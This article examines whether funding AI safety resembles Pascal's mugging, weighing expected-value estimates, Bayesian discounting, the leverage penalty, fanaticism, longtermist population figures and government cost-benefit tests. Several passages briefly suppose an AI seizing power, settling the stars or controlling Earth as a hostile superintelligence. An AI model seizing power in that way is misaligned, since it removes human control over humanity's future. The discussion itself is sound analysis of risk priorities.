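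Wiblin's own estimates are rough. He asked readers who doubted his guess to accept it so that he could keep the post short. In a later example, he gave each member of a five-person research team a 0.006% chance of making advanced AI significantly safer, 60,000 times the bottom of his earlier range. One commenter on Lewis's essay proposed that a probability is Pascalian when it is more or less made up and could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. On that view, a one-in-a-trillion chance would be a fine reason to act if it came from a good model of asteroid orbits.

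The voting comparison shows that a small *d* is not an objection in itself, but it gives no reason to believe any particular value of *d* for AI safety. The lack of measurement doesn't show that *d* is negligible either. As with Szabo's estimates, the average of the plausible values may still be large enough to act on, so a sceptic needs some reason to think the higher ones are much less likely.

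### Discounting speculative estimates

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, offered such a reason in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). He compared a new restaurant with three online reviews averaging 5 stars to an older one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. The older one is probably better, because three high ratings could easily be a fluke. BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers, allows for this by adding ten imaginary reviews of 3.66 stars, the site's average, to each beer's real ones. Under that rule, the new restaurant would score 3.97 and the older one 4.70.

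Karnofsky wanted donors to treat charities in a similar way. They should begin with a prior for how much good an action usually does, and let a new estimate move them only as far as its reliability justifies. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1. Someone then estimates an action's value at *X*, with an error whose standard deviation is *s*. If both follow a bell curve, the adjusted value is

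*X* / (*s*² + 1).

An estimate of 10 with an error of 1 shrinks to 5. Karnofsky assumed that the error in a mugger's claim is as large as the claim itself, which makes the adjusted value *X* / (*X*² + 1). A claim of 10 is then worth about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 about 0.001, so promising more makes the mugger's offer worth less. If we instead assume a fixed chance that the mugger is wrong, even one as high as 99.99%, the mugger can overcome it by naming a bigger number.

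Brennan makes a related point about the optimizer's curse. Someone who picks the best-looking of many options will tend to pick one they have overestimated, and the more speculative the options are, the larger the overestimate is likely to be.

Toby Ord, a philosopher who co-founded the charity Giving What We Can, replied under Karnofsky's post that he agreed with adjusting estimates but thought a bell curve was the wrong prior for a case like the mugger's. Under a bell curve, a value ten standard deviations above the mean is more than 10²¹ times less likely than an average one. Karnofsky's model therefore nearly rules out exceptional results before anyone looks at the evidence. Other critics gave a real example of such a result, pointing out that vaccination in poor countries saves lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical life-saving charity in rich ones.

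The model's most striking result also depends on the assumption that the error grows as fast as the claim. If *s* stayed at 3, the adjusted value would be a tenth of *X* however large *X* was. The assumption fits a mugger who can name any number he likes, but it fits AI safety less well if the stakes are the eight billion people now alive and only *d* is a guess.

A large discount still seems reasonable. If the chance of making a difference were cut from one in a million to one in a billion, a whole career would save eight lives in expectation, and many people could save more than that by donating to health charities in poor countries. AI safety would then be the worse choice in an ordinary comparison between charities, whether or not it is a mugging.

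Karnofsky applied this to a real charity, the Singularity Institute, which GiveWell's readers kept asking him to evaluate. In May 2012 he declined to recommend it. Some supporters had told him that the stakes justified donating if there was "even an infinitesimal chance" that the institute was right. He rejected that reasoning and noted that the institute's leading figures seemed to reject it too. He also found the institute's case poorly argued. Its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, accepted that most of Karnofsky's complaints were either correct or ones the institute had not answered in clear writing.

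The institute later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. In an email conversation released by MIRI (2014), Karnofsky gives a comic retelling of the dispute in which he calls the case weak and LessWrong protests, "But if there's even a chance!" Some supporters of AI safety evidently argued as the mugger does. Karnofsky called existential risk reduction a fairly promising area for philanthropy and planned to investigate it further.

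### The leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a different reason for doubting claims of great influence. If one person's choice settles the fate of a million people, at most one of them can be the person choosing. Someone who knows nothing yet about their own place in the world should therefore think it very unlikely that they are that person. This reduction in probability is called the leverage penalty. In the simple version given by the EA Forum's entry *Pascal's Mugging*, the chance of being able to affect 10ⁿ people is roughly 1 in 10ⁿ. A mugger who claims ten times as many victims is then ten times less credible, so he gains nothing by raising the number.

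Yudkowsky raised the main objection in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013). In it, a mugger offers to save a googolplex of lives (1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros). The victim refuses, citing a prior probability of one in a googolplex. The mugger then tears open the sky to reveal himself at a console, and the victim still refuses. Each bit of evidence doubles a claim's odds, so overcoming this prior would take more than 10¹⁰⁰ bits. Human eyes send the brain about a million bits a second, so nothing the victim could ever see would be enough.

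A few days later, a colleague shows the victim some simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the telescope data. If the equations are true, humanity's descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex of people, which would give people alive today enormous influence. The victim has to reject the equations for that reason alone. A rule that makes us reject well-supported physics because it would make us important can't be right as it stands.

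Yudkowsky found a partial fix. If the torn sky is a billion times more likely when the mugger is honest, the victim should raise the probability from one in a googolplex to a billion in a googolplex. Multiplying by a googolplex of lives gives a billion expected lives, so the victim should pay. The decision now depends on the strength of the evidence, and the mugger can't improve his offer by naming a larger number. Yudkowsky was still uneasy that the victim would pay while almost certain that paying would achieve nothing. His best proposal was to combine this penalty with the usual one for complicated hypotheses, and he called the problem wide open.

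The penalty is much milder for AI risk. The prior probability of being able to affect everyone now alive is about one in eight billion, and 33 bits of evidence would raise it to even odds. Yudkowsky also considered a future of 10⁸⁰ century-long lives, and thought that being able to affect it would require about 226 bits. He argued that ordinary experience provides that much evidence, because hardly any of those lives would include the experience of living on Earth before that future began.

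His reply explains how people alive today could discover that they are in an unusually influential position. But a donor also needs evidence that a particular research project will work, and looking around a room on Earth doesn't provide it.

### When safety work backfires

Thornley's stranger either fixes the coin or does nothing, but safety work can also make a catastrophe more likely. A commenter on the story pointed this out and added that most people in the field seem to think some respected projects increase the risk, though they disagree about which ones. Thornley agreed that the chance of causing a catastrophe belongs in the calculation. So *d* is the chance of averting a catastrophe minus the chance of causing one. If a project has a three-in-a-million chance of averting extinction and a two-in-a-million chance of causing it, *d* is one in a million. If those chances are reversed,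 the project causes 8,000 expected deaths.

Karnofsky made this criticism in 2012 of the Singularity Institute, which wanted a theory for building a "Friendly" AI, one whose goals fit what humans want. He imagined that its researchers had built one and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument for its safety. He still put the chance of disaster at over 90% if they switched it on, because they would be relying on a complicated, untested theory.

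He thought it safer to build AI as a tool, like Google Maps, which suggests a route and lets the driver decide whether to take it. He believed the institute was increasing the risk by encouraging people to build AI that acts on its own, and that withholding money from it would probably serve its mission better than donating.

A donor who has no idea whether a project helps or harms should treat *d* as close to zero. Larger stakes don't change this, because they multiply the possible harm as much as the possible benefit. But donors can investigate whether a project is likely to raise or lower the risk, as Karnofsky tried to do, and stop funding the ones that look harmful. The danger of backfire is also hard to reconcile with the view that individual efforts are too small to matter. If a small institute can noticeably raise the chance of a catastrophe by promoting a dangerous design, then someone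 can noticeably lower it by persuading the institute to promote a safer one.

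## Does the case rest on a small chance of a vast future?

Most of the calculations so far have counted only the eight billion people now alive. Many of the best-known arguments for reducing existential risk also count everyone who would live later if humanity survived. There could be so many of them that even a tiny *d* gives a huge number of expected lives. The questions here are whether *q*, the chance that those people would exist if there were no catastrophe, is tiny, and whether the argument fails without them.

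### Where the astronomical numbers come from

Bostrom, who wrote the dialogue between Pascal and the mugger, also made one of the standard calculations, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He supposed that Earth will stay habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time. That allows 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Lowering existential risk by even one millionth of one percentage point (*d* = 10⁻⁸) is then worth 10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸ lives, or a hundred million.

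The multiplication is correct, but it sets *q* to 1, which assumes that humanity would certainly last the whole billion years if it avoided this catastrophe. If the chance of lasting that long is one in a hundred, and we ignore shorter futures, the answer falls to a million lives. Bostrom still thought his figure was conservative, because it leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers.

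The philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021) use such numbers to compare charities in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. Strong longtermism is the view that in our most important choices today, the best options are those with the best effects on the far future, which they take to begin about a century from now. A later version of the paper appears in *Essays on Longtermism*, edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025).

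The 2021 paper uses insecticide-treated bednets as its benchmark for helping people soon. Nets save a life for about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives. For AI, Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe this century, well below the 1% to 10% they attribute to expert opinion. They also assume that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1% of the cases where one would otherwise happen. Together these assumptions make *d* one in 100,000 for $1 billion, or one in a trillion for $100. They then multiply *d* by three estimates of the expected number of future people.

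| Estimate | Expected future people | One way to reach it | Lives saved per $100 on AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 10²⁴ | 1-in-1,000 chance of filling the solar system | 1 trillion |
| Low | 10¹⁸ | 1-in-a-billion chance of filling the solar system | 1 million |
| Restricted | 10¹⁴ | a million years on Earth, with 10 billion lives per century | 100 |

The solar-system future in the table contains 10²⁷ biological people. Greaves and MacAskill also describe a galaxy of digital minds with 10⁴⁵ lives, and they admit that the largest scenario anyone finds possible tends to dominate the average. They offer the smaller estimates because they share the worry that the argument would otherwise depend on tiny credences in speculative futures.

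On the restricted estimate, AI safety still beats bednets by a factor of 4,000, but further spending on asteroid detection or pandemics does not beat them. The case for AI safety therefore best survives a modest view of the future, but it also has the weakest measurements behind it. Greaves and MacAskill say there is no hard quantitative evidence on what AI safety work achieves. They calculate that $100 would save only 0.001 lives if the chance of catastrophe were 0.001% and $1 billion removed only 0.001% of that chance. They find this combination of assumptions unreasonable, but acknowledge that others disagree.

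An AI that seized power might also settle the stars and create vast numbers of conscious beings, and the catastrophe would then be how badly their lives went. This possibility matters even to people who see nothing bad in future generations never existing, but the calculation still depends on a very large future population.

### A pint to save humanity

Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021) turns these population figures into a mugging. A stranger in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a drink. He says that a secret organisation is preparing a plague that will kill everyone, and that the brewery that makes the beer is developing the only vaccine. The brewery will lose its electricity unless it sells one more £2 pint. The descendant gives the plague a one-in-a-billion chance and the story about the brewery one in a million, which makes one in a quadrillion for both. Since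 ten quadrillion people might live in the future, buying the pint saves ten lives in expectation.

Pascal then notices that the calculation leaves out *q*. Humanity could survive this plague and die out later, and he is 99% sure that it will die out before the billion years are up. Including *q* cuts the pint's value to 0.1 lives, or about 200 days by the mugger's reckoning, but Pascal still buys it.

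The case for his purchase depends on the vast future. Counting only people now alive, the pint saves eight millionths of a life, whereas £2 spent on bednets would save at least 0.0005, around 60 times as much. With the future included, the pint does far more good than the bednets. Pascal's *q* of one in a hundred is quite ordinary, though. The story is ridiculous because *d* is so small, and a big enough future can outweigh even so small a probability.

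The mugger adds that Pascal will always face such choices. If Pascal drives to one shop, he might collide with a diplomat on the way to sign a peace treaty. Pascal invents an equally silly story about the other shop, whose bright orange packaging might make politicians impulsive, and hopes that the two cancel out. The mugger answers that they would have to cancel exactly, as Yudkowsky argued about finite stakes.

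### The dilemma over fanaticism

The mugger jokes that Pascal could stop maximising expected value. Many people would like to, at least in cases like one that Greaves and MacAskill describe, where one option saves a thousand people for certain and the other has a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a million lives in expectation, but whoever takes it will almost certainly save no one and let a thousand people die. Fanaticism implies that, however small the chance of success, a large enough payoff makes the gamble better than the sure thing.

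Rejecting fanaticism has a drawback, which Beckstead and Thomas illustrate with a sequence of gambles in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. Suppose you are certain to save a thousand people, and someone offers you a 99% chance of saving ten thousand instead. That looks like a good trade. Each later offer multiplies the current probability by 0.99 and the number of people saved by ten. After 1,000 trades the chance of saving anyone is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 4 in 100,000. After about 3,700 it is one in 10 quadrillion, the chance Pascal gave Bostrom's mugger of keeping his promise.

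If every trade is an improvement, the final long shot seems better than saving a thousand people for certain. Anyone who won't accept that must either reject one of the trades or give up transitivity, which implies that a series of improvements ends with something better than it began with. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory "timid" if it rejects one of the trades. At some point in the sequence, such a theory holds that no prize, however large, makes up for a tiny loss of probability. A theory that puts a ceiling on utility is timid in this way.

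Hayden Wilkinson accepts the long shot in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022), because he thinks the alternatives are worse. He argues, for example, that if value has a ceiling and every life in history counts towards it, whether a gamble on future lives is worth taking might depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, although nothing anyone does now can affect them. Opponents of fanaticism may even prefer the sure thing before learning about Egypt, while knowing that they would prefer the gamble whatever they learned.

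These problems are serious, but they don't settle what to do about AI. Fanaticism is a claim about every probability, however small, and prizes of any size. Someone could reject it by refusing to gamble at odds worse than one in a quadrillion and still fund AI safety. Accepting it would mean considering the pint and Pascal's original wager as well as AI safety.

### Ignoring small probabilities

Bradley Monton defends probability discounting in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). He argues that people who maximise expected utility will sometimes needlessly end up poor and close to death, because a large enough prize can lead them to stake everything on a bet they will almost certainly lose.

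The usual objection to ignoring small probabilities is that the size of a probability depends on how we describe the risk. A century has about 53 million minutes, so a steady 1-in-100 risk per century is also a risk of about 1 in 5.3 billion per minute. Someone who ignored everything below one in a million would take the risk seriously over the century but dismiss it in every minute. Lewis proposes counting a risk if it is large enough under some reasonable grouping, which avoids this problem. But people can then argue about which groupings are reasonable, and a donor to AI safety will want their donation grouped with all the others to make the probability larger.

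Greaves and MacAskill doubt that the probabilities in their argument are so small that a whole society would be fanatical to act on them. Cycling 35 miles or driving 500 carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a helmet or a seat belt. On their figures, spending $1 billion lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by ten times the risk of death on such a trip. They concede that the one-in-ten-billion reduction from a $10,000 donation may be too small to count. They still regard fanaticism as one of the most likely places for their argument to fail.

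Their comparison with seat belts includes *d* but not *q*. The solar-system future makes the difference only if the spending prevents a catastrophe and humanity then fills the solar system. If the chance of filling it is 1 in 1,000, as in one way of reaching the main estimate, the joint probability is one in 100 million. For the low estimate, it is one in 100 trillion. A rule of ignoring probabilities below one in a million would exclude both.

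The same threshold might not exclude a future of a million years on Earth. If that future has a 10% chance, the joint probability is exactly one in a million, and the future adds 10¹³ expected people. Spending $100 on AI safety would then save ten lives, 400 times as many as spending it on bednets. So discounting small probabilities can remove the astronomical numbers and still leave AI safety well ahead. To change the ranking, a critic has to doubt that the spending works or that humanity has much chance of lasting a million years.

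### If the danger never passes

Thorstad, whose criticism of the power-seeking argument gave a reason to lower *p*, has also asked what follows if existential risk is high. Thorstad's *High Risk, Low Reward* starts from a simple model by the philosopher Toby Ord. Each century of human life has the same value *v*, and each carries the same risk *r* of extinction from all causes. The expected value of the future is then

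*v*(1 − *r*) / *r*.

The future is worth about a thousand centuries if the risk is 0.1% per century, but only four if it is 20%, because at the higher risk humanity would probably not survive long enough for a vast future to matter.

Now suppose an action lowers the risk in this century alone. If it removes a fraction *f* of that risk, its value is *fv*, whatever *r* is. Halving the risk is worth half a century of human life, whether it goes from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. If the action instead lowers the risk by a fixed number of percentage points, *d*, its value is *dv*/*r*, which falls as *r* rises. A reduction of 0.1 percentage points is worth half a century when *r* is 0.2%, but only half a year when *r* is 20%.

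This greatly reduces the longtermist estimates. With 10 billion lives and a 20% risk of extinction per century, preventing extinction now gains 50 billion lives on average, compared with 100 trillion on the restricted estimate. Greaves and MacAskill's $100 would then save 0.05 lives instead of 100. That is still twice as many as the same money would save through bednets, but an error of a factor of two in any of their guesses could put bednets ahead.

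Thorstad tries several ways of restoring the larger value. If the value of a century grows steadily, so that the hundredth from now is worth a hundred times as much as this one, removing a tenth of this century's 20% risk is still worth only half a century at present value. If value grows with the square of the number of centuries, the same reduction is worth 4.5 centuries. Without growth, removing a tenth of the risk from every future century is worth only five-ninths of a century.

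A more promising reply is that the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that civilisations pass through a "time of perils" between gaining the power to destroy themselves and learning to control it. In Thorstad's version of the model, if the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.01% per century afterwards, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 160 centuries. If the perils last 20 centuries, the same reduction is worth three centuries, and if they last 50, almost all of the benefit falls in the present century.

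Thorstad compares this with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger will end after the weekend, it makes sense to spend heavily on surviving until Monday. If it will last all year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

He finds little evidence that the danger will soon pass. Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids, but a hostile superintelligence that controlled Earth could probably reach Mars too. Hopes that humanity will grow wiser are vague, and they would have to justify expecting an enormous fall in risk. However, he sets aside the possibility that AI will end the danger, for example by putting civilisation under an entity able to manage its other risks. This is a large gap in the argument as it applies to AI, because many people who fear AI think its arrival will settle humanity's future one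 way or the other.

The reply affects the sum even if we aren't confident in it. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the perils last two centuries and that the risk then falls to one in a million per century. That possibility alone makes removing a tenth of this century's risk worth about 160 centuries. A 1% chance is not Pascalian, but someone who lowers it to one in a billion and makes the later future a billion times longer to compensate is reasoning like the mugger.

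### What remains without the vast future

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley set aside the far future and apply the cost-benefit test that US agencies use for road safety and pollution. They expect a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters to cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They think it would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

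The world has fewer than nine billion people, so such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine of them. If Americans are as likely to die as anyone else, the package cuts each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 American lives in expectation. US agencies value a life by what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk. At $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, the lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, well above the cost. About $517 billion of the benefit goes to Americans already alive.

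This sum depends on *d* but not on *q*. Shulman and Thornley defend the 0.1-point reduction mostly by asking readers to imagine many worlds that fit our evidence, and to agree that the package would prevent a catastrophe in one out of a thousand of them. They consider this a low bar and think a 0.5-point reduction is more likely.

Only a small share of the package, up to $10 billion, would go to AI safety and governance. At the cautious value placed on American lives, that spending would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by about one in 65,000. Greaves and MacAskill's assumption of one in 100,000 for each $1 billion would be enough if it held for all $10 billion and the benefit came within the decade. A sceptic who rejects that assumption is disputing whether the work is effective.

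Thorstad accepts that some efforts to reduce existential risk may be worth their cost for people alive today. He disputes that they are astronomically more important than work on problems such as poverty, and the cost-benefit argument does not show that they are. Worldwide, cutting the chance of five billion deaths by 0.1 percentage points saves five million lives in expectation. If this costs $400 billion, each life saved costs $80,000, or $16,000 if the same money cuts the chance by 0.5 points. Both figures are low for a government that values each citizen's life at $7 million, but they are higher than the $4,000 it costs to save a life with bednets.

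Greaves and MacAskill's figures give a similar result if we count only the eight billion people now alive. On those figures, $100 spent on AI safety saves 0.008 lives, or one life per $12,500, which makes it about a third as good as bednets. If the chance of catastrophe is 5% instead of 0.1%, and spending still removes 1% of that risk, saving a life costs $250 and AI safety is 16 times as good as bednets. So AI safety can come out ahead without counting the far future, but only if the chance of catastrophe is fairly high and the money does reduce it.

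Strong longtermism would give the work priority on much weaker assumptions. Shulman and Thornley think that makes it a poor guide for democratic governments, because it would justify extreme sacrifices now, such as cutting pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies, for minuscule reductions in risk. Greaves and MacAskill defend a claim about where more money would do the most good today, when the world spends very little on improving the far future. They are not sure it would still hold if a tenth of the world's income already went to the best work of this kind.
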